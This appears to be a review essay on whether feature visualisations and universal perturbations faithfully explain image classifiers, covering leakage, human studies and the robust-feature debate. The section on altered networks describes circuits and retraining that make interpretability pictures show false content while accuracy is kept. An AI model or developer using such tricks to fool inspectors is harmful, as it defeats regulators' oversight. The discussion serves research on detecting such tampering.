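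Even so, the standard classifiers' gradients highlighted the square as well as the digit. Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradients were marking every place where a digit could appear, an effect they call feature leakage. When they put the digit at the top of every image, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They also proved that, for a simplified dataset and a very wide network with one hidden layer, the gradient can be equally large everywhere the signal might occur.

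Feature leakage is an error in a saliency map, which is supposed to explain one image, but it matters much less in a picture of a class. If a perturbation for "0" contained a zero in both halves, it would correctly show that the classifier responds to a zero in either place. A prominent square, however, would be a real failure. BlockMNIST is small, so running the perturbation loop on it would be a first test that takes little compute.

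For ordinary photographs, Shah and colleagues used a measure called DiffROAR. They ranked each photograph's pixels by the size of the gradient and trained a new network on only the top-ranked share. They then trained another network on the bottom share and subtracted its accuracy from the first network's. If the top 10% of pixels gave 60% accuracy and the bottom 10% gave 65%, the score would be −5 points. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the scores were negative whenever they kept less than 40% of the pixels, which means the pixels with the largest gradients were less informative than those with the smallest.

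That result is worrying for a method that builds pictures from gradients, although averaging over many photographs may reduce the problem. DiffROAR can't be applied directly, because a universal perturbation doesn't rank the pixels of any particular photograph. The retrained networks also show which pixels contain information about the class, but the original network may not have used that information.

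A planted feature would give a clearer answer. One could add a small green square to 90% of the training photographs of nails, and a small red square to 90% of the photographs in every class. The red square is a decoy, since it doesn't help predict the label. If the trained classifier recognises 95% of nails with the green square and 40% without it, its picture for "nail" should show the green square clearly and the red one faintly or not at all. Repeating this with the green square on 30% or 60% of the nail photographs would show whether a feature becomes more prominent in the picture as the classifier relies on it more. A method that failed with coloured squares would not deserve much trust, though one that passed could still fail with something as complicated as a nail head.

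### Networks altered to show a false picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed how far a picture can depart from what a network does with photographs. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1 that gives one answer for photographs and another for feature visualisations. Its output is

*A* = max(0, *D* − *kE*) + max(0, *F* + *kE* − *k*)

Here *F* is the network's response to feathers, *D* is its response to doughnuts, and *k* is a large constant. *E* comes from a separate detector and is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a feature visualisation. With *k* = 100 and invented responses, the circuit works like this:

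| Input | *E* | *D* | *F* | First term | Second term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Unfinished feature visualisation | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The output responds to feathers in photographs, but a feature visualisation of it shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues could swap all the visualisations between classes, or make them show the Mona Lisa, by adding a similar circuit for every class. Swapping them lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the detector was right 99.5% of the time.

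A second trick doesn't need a detector. Feature visualisations usually activate a network much more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers added units to a ResNet-50 that stay at zero until the response exceeds anything a photograph produces. The visualisations for all 512 channels in one layer then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

Perturbations should be somewhat harder to fake. The loop starts with unaltered photographs, so on the first pass the detector would classify them correctly and the gradient would lead towards real features. The size limit should also keep the network's responses closer to normal. But someone could train a detector to recognize faintly perturbed photographs, and it would lead the gradient away from real features on later passes. Channelling is even easier to fool because it feeds the network only the perturbation, which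 looks nothing like a photograph.

An inspector could find added circuits by examining the network's design. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) avoids this by retraining the existing weights with two losses, one to change the picture and one to preserve the network's internal representations. Without the second loss, the network could keep its accuracy but change how it reaches its answers, and the changed picture might then correctly show how the network now works.

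Selecting real photographs can also give misleading results. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, manipulated networks so that misleading images produced the highest activations, even when the images came from an existing dataset. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) describes one attack that changes both synthetic and natural examples, and another that changes whole circuits of connected units.

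These attacks matter to a regulator who inspects a company's model. They reveal little about a network that nobody has tampered with, except that a network can classify photographs accurately and still produce a picture that misrepresents what it has learned.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unaltered Inception-V1. If a feature visualisation for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. They chose ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each, and used rank correlation to compare the activations that visualisations and photographs produced throughout the network. They then rescaled the correlations so that two photographs of different classes score 0 and two of the same class score 1. For example, if photographs of different classes have a correlation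 of 0.3 and photographs of the same class have a correlation of 0.5, a visualisation with a correlation of 0.35 with photographs of its class scores (0.35 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.25.

Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations scored about 0, meaning they resembled photographs of their own class no more than photographs of another class did. The scores rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes photographs.

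The conclusion is a little too strong. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and a synthetic image has unusual edges and colours everywhere. A pencil drawing of a cat might also score badly, even though it shows real features of cats. Geirhos and colleagues accept differences in the early layers but reasonably expect a match in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects. Including drawings and cut-out photographs would show how much of the gap comes from style.

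The test would work well for perturbations. One could add the "nail" perturbation to photographs of lorries and score the activations at each layer, with 0 matching the unaltered lorries and higher scores closer to photographs of nails. Any successful perturbation will score high at the output, so the middle layers are more informative. If the score rises steadily through them, the perturbation is probably producing parts of nails. If it stays near 0 until the last layer or two, the perturbation produces the label through a different process from the one the model uses for real nails.

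Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing where a function is highest and lowest is very little help in predicting the rest of it. For example, two units' responses might both rise from 0 to 1 as some property of the image goes from 0 to 1. They can have the same extremes even if, halfway along, one is still at 0 and the other has already reached 1. The proof covers the worst case, and real networks may be easier to predict. It also doesn't strictly apply to perturbations, which start from photographs and needn't reach an extreme. But many different classifiers could still agree on 256 perturbed photographs and disagree on ordinary ones.

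### Helping people predict the answer

A useful picture should help people predict what the network will do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people either feature visualisations or real photographs that strongly excited one channel of Inception V1, then asked which of two new photographs would also excite it.

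| Reference images | Correct with feature visualisations | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Only one reference image (second experiment, 23 people) | 65% | 73% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the visualisations helped, but ordinary photographs helped more. People also answered almost four seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than beginners, and channels chosen for their clear visualisations gave only a small improvement that could be due to chance. The task was as easy as possible, because each pair contained one photograph with a very high activation and one with a very low one.

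This task doesn't reveal one weakness of photographs. If every photograph that excites a channel shows a nail in a plank, people can't tell whether the channel responds to the nail or the wood. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tests for this weakness by asking people which of two altered versions of an image excites a unit more. Geirhos and colleagues report that photographs did better than synthetic images in this experiment too, although synthetic images should have had the advantage because they can show a feature by itself.

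For perturbations, a better task would be to show people two photographs of nails and have them pick the one with the higher "nail" logit. If the choice were between a nail and a lorry, anyone who knew that the perturbation stood for "nail" could guess the answer from the label alone. One group would see only the word "nail", a second would also see the channelled perturbation, and a third would see the nine photographs with the highest "nail" logits. If the second group did no better than the first, the perturbation would be giving people no useful information beyond the label.

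### Pasting a real object into a photograph

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, went from a synthetic picture to a prediction about real objects. They studied a ResNet-50 in four steps:

1. Choose a source class and a target label, such as "bee" and "fly".
2. Compute small synthetic images that make the network label photographs of bees as flies wherever they appear in the photograph.
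3. Look for something in these images that resembles a real object.
4. Paste a photograph of that object into photographs of bees and check whether the label changes.

The synthetic images for "fly" contained coloured balls, which suggested that the network would classify a bee with coloured balls as a fly. Traffic lights have coloured circles, so the researchers pasted one into a photograph of a bee. The network's prediction changed from "bee" at 55% to "fly" at 97%. Similarly, adding a blue object could change its prediction from "Indian elephant" to "African elephant".

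This result is more impressive than a fly-like shape in a picture because nobody would guess from the word "fly" that a traffic light matters. The pasted object is also an ordinary photograph, so it lacks the faint texture that might be causing the classifier's response to a synthetic image. The image generator that produced the synthetic images could have introduced the coloured balls, but it was not used in the final test.

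However, Casper and colleagues could try up to ten objects for most of their pairs of classes, and they print the six best results out of 50 photographs. They fairly describe the evaluation as a proof of concept. They don't report how often an unrelated object of the same size, such as a teapot, would have made the classifier label the same bees as flies.

The source class seems to matter. Casper and colleagues found little sign of traffic lights in feature visualisations for "fly", and found those for "African elephant" no bluer than those for "Indian elephant". They suggest that a method has to start from photographs of bees to find what turns a bee into a fly. If so, the explaining version of Akhtar and colleagues' method would probably miss such features because its base set is mixed, but the fooling version has a source class and might find them.

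### Why a risky prediction counts for more

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a classifier does or doesn't use round nail heads. A picture that seems to show nail heads might appear 90% of the time if the classifier uses them, but also 70% of the time if it doesn't, since viewers who know the label are quick to see a resemblance. Seeing the resemblance then raises the probability that the classifier uses nail heads from 50% to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 56%.

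Suppose they predict that pasting in a particular round-headed object will change the label. This might work 80% of the time if the classifier uses nail heads and 10% of the time if it doesn't. A success raises the probability that it uses nail heads from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. The prediction is better evidence because it would probably have failed if the classifier didn't use nail heads.

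Trying ten objects and reporting only the best result loses most of the evidence a single test would provide. If the attempts are independent, at least one would succeed 65% of the time even when the idea is wrong, and almost always when it is right. A success would therefore raise the probability that the idea is right only to about 61%. The experimenter should choose the object, the photographs and the measure of success in advance, and report every result.

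Even a fair and successful pasting test shows only that a natural-looking feature can change the classifier's answer. The classifier may not normally rely on that feature, since very few photographs of flies, for example, contain traffic lights. To find out whether it does, one has to remove the feature from photographs of the class.

For a channelled perturbation, the two tests could work together. Suppose people who don't know the label describe the picture for "nail" as rows of round metal heads, with hardly any shafts. That suggests two predictions:

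- Pasting upholstery tacks into photographs of bare planks should raise the "nail" logit more than pasting coins of the same size.
- Covering the heads in photographs of real nails should lower the logit more than covering an equal area of the shafts.

As in the earlier tests, the logit is a better measure than the label. When Casper and colleagues pasted a small photograph of the target class into random photographs, the network gave that class an average probability of only 0.24%.

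Suppose the tacks raise the logit by 4 and the coins by 0.5, but covering the heads lowers it by only 1 and covering the shafts lowers it by 5. Then the first prediction succeeds but the second fails. The classifier responds to the round metal heads shown in the picture, but on real photographs it depends mostly on the shafts, which the picture left out.

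## Robust classifiers and the dispute over human-like features

A picture for "nail" that shows only the heads leaves out the shafts, which a person could recognise if they were shown. But several researchers argue that standard classifiers depend heavily on patterns people can't recognise, so a readable picture will always leave out much of what the classifier uses. Jalwana and colleagues designed their method partly to answer this argument.

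### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the argument its fullest form. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and features scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0

and robustly useful if

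E[min *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] > 0

where the minimum is over all the small changes *δ* that an attacker may make to each image. A non-robust feature predicts the label on unaltered images, but an attacker can cancel or reverse the relation.

Suppose a classifier separates dogs (+1) from cats (−1) with two measurements. One measures a broad outline and averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. The other measures a faint texture and averages +0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both follow a normal distribution and an attacker can shift each measurement by 0.3, the results are:

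| Measurement used alone | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | 84% | 76% |
| Texture | 98% | 16% |

Standard training rewards accuracy on unaltered images, so the classifier will rely mainly on the texture. An attack reverses the texture but barely changes the outline, so a person still sees a dog. Tsipras and colleagues had described a simpler model of such features a year earlier.

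Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Methods that make explanations readable by adding assumptions about how they should look would hide features the model uses. Also in 2019, Logan Engstrom and colleagues proposed robust training as a way to bring a network's representation closer to human perception. Jalwana and colleagues object that this lowers accuracy and takes far more computation.

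### Training on labels that look wrong

The main evidence for non-robust features is an experiment in which a new classifier can learn only from perturbations:

1. Take a training photograph, such as one of a dog.
2. Choose a new label at random, such as "cat".
3. Compute a small perturbation that makes a standard classifier label this photograph "cat", and add it.
4. Store the result with the label "cat". To a person it is a photograph of a dog with the wrong label.
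5. Do the same for every training photograph, and train a new classifier on the results.
6. Test the new classifier on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

Because the new labels are random, what people see in the photographs doesn't help to predict the labels. If the perturbations exploited meaningless quirks of the original classifier, the new classifier would do no better than chance on ordinary photographs.

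In a harder version, Ilyas and colleagues chose the new label by a fixed rule, so that every image of a dog might be relabelled "cat". Visible dog features would then always appear with the label "cat" during training, and a classifier that learned this association would misclassify real dogs.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
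| Perturbed, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would achieve 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing result, because the classifiers learned enough from the perturbations to label many real photographs correctly, even though relying on the visible objects in the training images would have led to wrong answers.

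In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features from the training images. For each training photograph, they started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until a robust classifier's last layer of features responded to it as it did to the original. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. When they used a standard classifier to make the images, the results tended to look more like the unrelated starting photographs than like the originals, but a new network trained on them still classified well. So an image can contain most of the features a standard classifier uses to recognise a class without looking to people like a member of that class.

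A small perturbation can slightly strengthen a robust feature too, and Gabriel Goh found that this leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version. It can't explain the fixed-rule result, where robust features point to the wrong label. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that a new network can't learn to classify from. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such perturbations exist, and claim only that non-robust features are one source of adversarial vulnerability.

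### The reply from Western Australia

Jalwana and colleagues find it paradoxical that a representation misaligned with human perception should perform human visual tasks so accurately. They also object that the evidence against standard classifiers comes from perturbations made for single images, and point to the nails and centipedes in their own pictures. In 2020 they wrote that this "drastically" weakens the argument for misalignment. Akhtar and colleagues repeated the claim in 2021 without "drastically".

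The pictures show that a standard classifier has learned something people would recognise, which Ilyas and colleagues never denied. In the example above, the classifier uses both the outline and the texture, so a picture of the outline would be accurate but would omit the texture, which is the more important measurement.

The two groups also mean different things by "faithful". Akhtar and colleagues consider a method faithful if it adds no outside model of what images look like, while Ilyas and colleagues also require an explanation to include the features the model relies on. The channelled pictures can meet the first standard and fail the second, because computing one perturbation for many images discards features that work on only a few of them. The dispute therefore depends on how much useful information this step discards.

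### The same experiment with universal perturbations

Park and colleagues measured this by repeating the random-label experiment on their ten-class set of ImageNet photographs, once with perturbations made for single images and once with universal ones. Universal perturbations of this size fail on some photographs, so the researchers kept only the photographs that the classifier assigned to the target class and cut the other training set to the same size.

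| Photographs and size limit | Accuracy after training on single-image perturbations | Accuracy after training on universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy in every row. The new classifiers learned very little from the universal perturbations, which are the ones with recognisable birds and trucks. For comparison, a ResNet-18 whose features keep their random starting values can exceed 30%.

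The accuracy falls as the base set grows, though not quite steadily:

| Images in the base set | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

The figure for 256 images is below 23.2%, probably because Park and colleagues used a single set of training options for this series but reported the best of several in the main comparison. The pictures become clearly readable at around 64 images, but much of the signal is lost before then. With a base set of 16, most of the signal is gone and the pictures are little more readable, so improved readability doesn't fully explain the loss.

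Sharing the size limit between two images, which would leave each with a weaker perturbation, doesn't explain much of the result. Single-image perturbations of half the size gave 76.6%, far above the 57.1% for pairs at full size. The variety of the images doesn't explain much either. Accuracy was 23.9% when all the images in a base set came from one broad class, such as dogs, and 27.1% when they came from one narrow class, such as a single breed. Even very similar photographs seem to need different non-robust changes.

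With accuracies this low, leakage from robust features is a more serious concern. Park and colleagues tested for it with ℓ∞ perturbations and a fixed rule for changing the labels. Accuracy fell from 26.5% to 19.1%, still well above guessing, so universal perturbations contain some non-robust signal. In another check, they trained only a final layer on existing features. Features from the original standard network gave 36.9%, those from a standard VGG16 26.4%, and those from a robust network 22.3%. The small gap between the last two suggests that leakage could account for a good part of the signal, so the fixed-rule test is the better evidence.

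### Visible, real and still minor

Non-robust features can be visible to people. Ilyas and colleagues describe them as brittle and therefore incomprehensible to people, but define them only by whether an attacker can reverse them. The bird's head in Park and colleagues' perturbation had no effect on a robust network at any strength, so it is probably a non-robust feature, yet people can see it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) also describes an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer had given to an adversarial image. They did well above chance on most images, though picking from a list is much easier than naming a class unprompted.

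A visible pattern can also affect the classifier while contributing little to its usual answers. Suppose a typical photograph of a bird gets a "bird" logit of 13, of which the head contributes 3 and twenty faint textures contribute 0.5 each. Adding a head to a photograph of a lorry raises the "bird" logit. But each texture may need a different pixel change in every photograph, depending on what is already there, in which case a universal perturbation shows only the head, which accounts for 3 of the 13 points.

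This would also explain the retraining results. Thousands of single-image perturbations together contain all twenty textures, so a new classifier can learn the whole set. Universal perturbations for "bird" repeat much the same head, which does little to help the classifier recognize a bird in the distance. Park and colleagues found that using more of these perturbations hardly raised accuracy, perhaps because they all looked alike. They got more varied pictures only by training a network on narrower labels. The outline of a chicken and the neck of an ostrich then appeared separately.

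However, the 23.2% figure measures how much a new network can learn from the visible pattern, not the share of the original classifier's decisions that the pattern explains. A feature can strongly affect one network's decisions and still be of little use for training another. These perturbations were also made without a seed image or channelling. Running the experiment on channelled perturbations would show whether the Western Australian method keeps more of the signal. It might well keep less, since channelling erases everything outside the most active regions.

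### Better images from a robust classifier

Akhtar and colleagues' second kind of evidence comes from a robust ResNet. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, by Santurkar and colleagues, had shown that following such a network's gradients can generate images, fill in missing areas (inpainting) and turn crude sketches into more realistic pictures. Akhtar and colleagues used the same network and the same limits on perturbation size with their own loop.

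For all three tasks, they replaced the random photographs in the base set with synthetic images. To make these, they shrank photographs of the target class to a quarter of their width and height, fitted a multivariate Gaussian distribution to the pixel values, drew 256 images from it and enlarged them. The seed was one of these images for generation, the damaged photograph for inpainting and the sketch for sketch editing. For inpainting, they added a penalty on changes outside the damaged area. They used channelling only for sketch editing.

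| Task and measure | Images | Akhtar and colleagues | Santurkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, classifier's confidence | 1,000 | 0.793 ± 0.171 | 0.712 ± 0.212 |
| Inpainting, PSNR (higher is better) | 1,000 | 22.31 ± 2.09 | 20.13 ± 2.53 |
| Inpainting, SSIM (higher is better) | 1,000 | 0.87 ± 0.07 | 0.79 ± 0.11 |
| Inpainting, LPIPS (lower is better) | 1,000 | 0.188 ± 0.079 | 0.191 ± 0.093 |
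| Sketch editing, classifier's confidence | 100 | 0.79 ± 0.108 | 0.76 ± 0.110 |

PSNR measures pixel error on a logarithmic scale. The improvement from 20.13 to 22.31 means the typical error fell from about 10% of the brightness range to about 8%. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas. LPIPS compares the activations that two images produce in a neural network, and is meant to match human judgements of similarity.

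If the ± figures are standard deviations, the gains in generation, PSNR and SSIM are much too large to be chance. But the images vary widely, so in generation a randomly chosen image from the new method would get a higher confidence than one from the old method only about 62% of the time. The difference in sketch editing is about twice its standard error, and the difference in LPIPS is smaller than its standard error. The repaired photographs are therefore closer to the originals pixel by pixel, but hardly any closer on LPIPS, which is intended to reflect what people see.

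Akhtar and colleagues attribute the better images to the explanatory nature of their perturbations, because the older method already used what they call the strongest gradient-based attack. This doesn't follow, because their loop also uses running averages, a check on the direction of each step and gradients from many images at once, any of which could make the search more effective. The confidence scores come from the classifier whose gradients were used to make the images, so a high score may show only that the search was good at raising it. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS avoid this problem by comparing the result with the real photograph, but they measure how well the method repairs photographs, not how well it explains a classifier.

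The synthetic base images cause another difficulty because they are based on photographs of the target class, which the explanation method avoids using. Typical colours and layouts can enter the result through the Gaussian distribution even if the classifier never learned them. The comparison may still be fair, since Akhtar and colleagues followed the earlier evaluation procedure closely, but it can't show that everything in the images came from the classifier. A better test would use a separate classifier to score the images, start both methods from identical inputs, and change one component of the loop at a time.

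Everyone agrees that robust classifiers have recognisable gradients, so even a perfect result would do little to settle the dispute. Akhtar and colleagues say that doing these tasks with standard classifiers would need "a more sophisticated external mechanism", since robust models encode the overall structure and texture of an image more clearly. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that the two kinds of classifier are about equally well aligned with human perception.

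### Why robust classifiers have recognisable gradients

The dog and cat example suggests one reason. The best linear classifier weights each measurement by its average for dogs divided by its variance, so the weight is 1 for the outline and 0.2 / 0.01 = 20 for the texture. These weights are also the gradient, so a picture of the gradient shows almost only texture. But the average dog differs from the average cat mainly in outline, and the angle between this difference and the gradient is 76°.

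Ilyas and colleagues prove that, in a model of this kind, robust training has the same effect as replacing each variance σ² with

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where λ gets smaller as the attacker gets stronger. With λ = 4, the variances become 1.46 and 0.31, the weights become 0.69 and 0.66, and the angle falls to 32°. The gradient now looks much more like the difference a person would notice. Accuracy on unaltered images falls from 98.7% to 88.2%, because the classifier makes less use of its most reliable measurement. The clearer picture is therefore a picture of a different classifier, and doesn't show what the standard one was using.

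*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reports a similar trade-off in trained networks: gradients became less interpretable almost steadily as accuracy rose. Training with an ℓ∞ limit on perturbations produced gradients with sparse, broken patterns, while an ℓ2 limit produced smoother patterns that covered more of the image. Some of what people see in a robust classifier's gradients therefore reflects the norm chosen for training.

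Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a more general account. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel arrays, and they call this part a manifold. From any photograph, a few directions lead to other realistic images, such as one with a slightly longer ear, but most lead to static. They prove that, for very small random changes, a model is insensitive to the unrealistic directions exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the realistic ones.

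An example with one realistic and one unrealistic direction illustrates the proof. The average squared change in the model's output is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. If the gradient's component is 3 in the realistic direction and 4 in the unrealistic one, the unrealistic direction accounts for 16 / (9 + 16), or 64%, of the model's sensitivity. If training reduces the unrealistic component from 4 to 1, that share falls to 10%, and the gradient points mostly towards other realistic images.

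Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, so it isn't obvious why it should favour realistic ones. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that the reason is the ordinary training loss. A classifier needs to react to realistic changes to tell the classes apart, so reducing that sensitivity increases its errors on the training photographs, while reducing its sensitivity to static does not. They acknowledge that they haven't rigorously proved this for real networks.

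Their measurements fit the idea. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of robust training, and estimated the realistic directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. At first, only the networks' sensitivity to unrealistic changes fell. With much more robust training, sensitivity to realistic changes fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. They also compared each gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image to make it more probable. The two were most alike at an intermediate level of robustness, so very heavy robust training makes gradients less recognisable again.

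In a further test, they added an irrelevant letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits. A standard network reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in a robust network. The researchers caution that when a dataset has many varied classes, its images may have no irrelevant part, because even backgrounds help to predict the label. This could easily be true of ImageNet.

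This account seems to conflict with the retraining experiment. If the noisy part of a standard classifier's gradient pointed only towards unrealistic images, it would be useless on real photographs, and a new classifier could not learn from it. The most likely explanation is that the autoencoder discards faint textures when it compresses an image. The estimate would then count a texture as unrealistic even if it occurs in real photographs and predicts their labels. Repeating the measurements with an autoencoder that preserves fine detail would test this explanation.

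Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial perturbations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with one another. This interference might explain perturbations like Nakkiran's, from which other networks learn nothing useful.

### Does robust training create the features or uncover them?

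If robust training only uncovers features that a standard model already has, that supports the Western Australian view that ordinary perturbations display those features badly. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give weak evidence that it does in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*. They retrained a vision transformer on blurred or noisy photographs. Its accuracy on heavily blurred photographs rose from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%, but the similarity between its internal features for a clean photograph and for the corrupted version changed little. Blur and random noise are very different from perturbations computed from gradients, so the same may not be true of robust training in the usual sense.

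Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. One of their methods retrains CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet photographs so that its output for a perturbed photograph stays close to the original encoder's output for the clean one. The text encoder doesn't change. They then start from a noisy grey image and adjust it until the retrained encoder's output for it matches the encoding of a chosen photograph or written description.

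Standard CLIP mostly produces noise in this test. The robust version recovers a photograph's subject, colours and layout, and even small pieces of text, from an output of only 640 numbers. Given a description, it produces recognisable images of famous paintings and public figures. It probably did not learn these from the ImageNet photographs, and its training rewarded staying close to the original encoder, so standard CLIP almost certainly contained this information already.

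Robust training also brought CLIP closer to human judgements. In a test of which of two images is more like a third, a standard convolutional version of CLIP agreed with people 87.2% of the time, and the robust version 90.6%. After both had further training on such judgements, they scored 95.4% and 95.3%, so the standard model could catch up without robust training. The robust models were less accurate at ordinary classification, as one would expect if they had lost some useful non-robust features.

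The pictures also depend on how they are computed. When Croce and colleagues optimised many altered copies of an image together, standard CLIP also produced meaningful pictures, although those from the robust versions were clearly better. Noise from a simple gradient search is therefore poor evidence that a standard model lacks recognisable features. But a better search shows only that the model has these features, and the retraining experiments suggest that a standard classifier also gets much of its accuracy from patterns the search leaves out.
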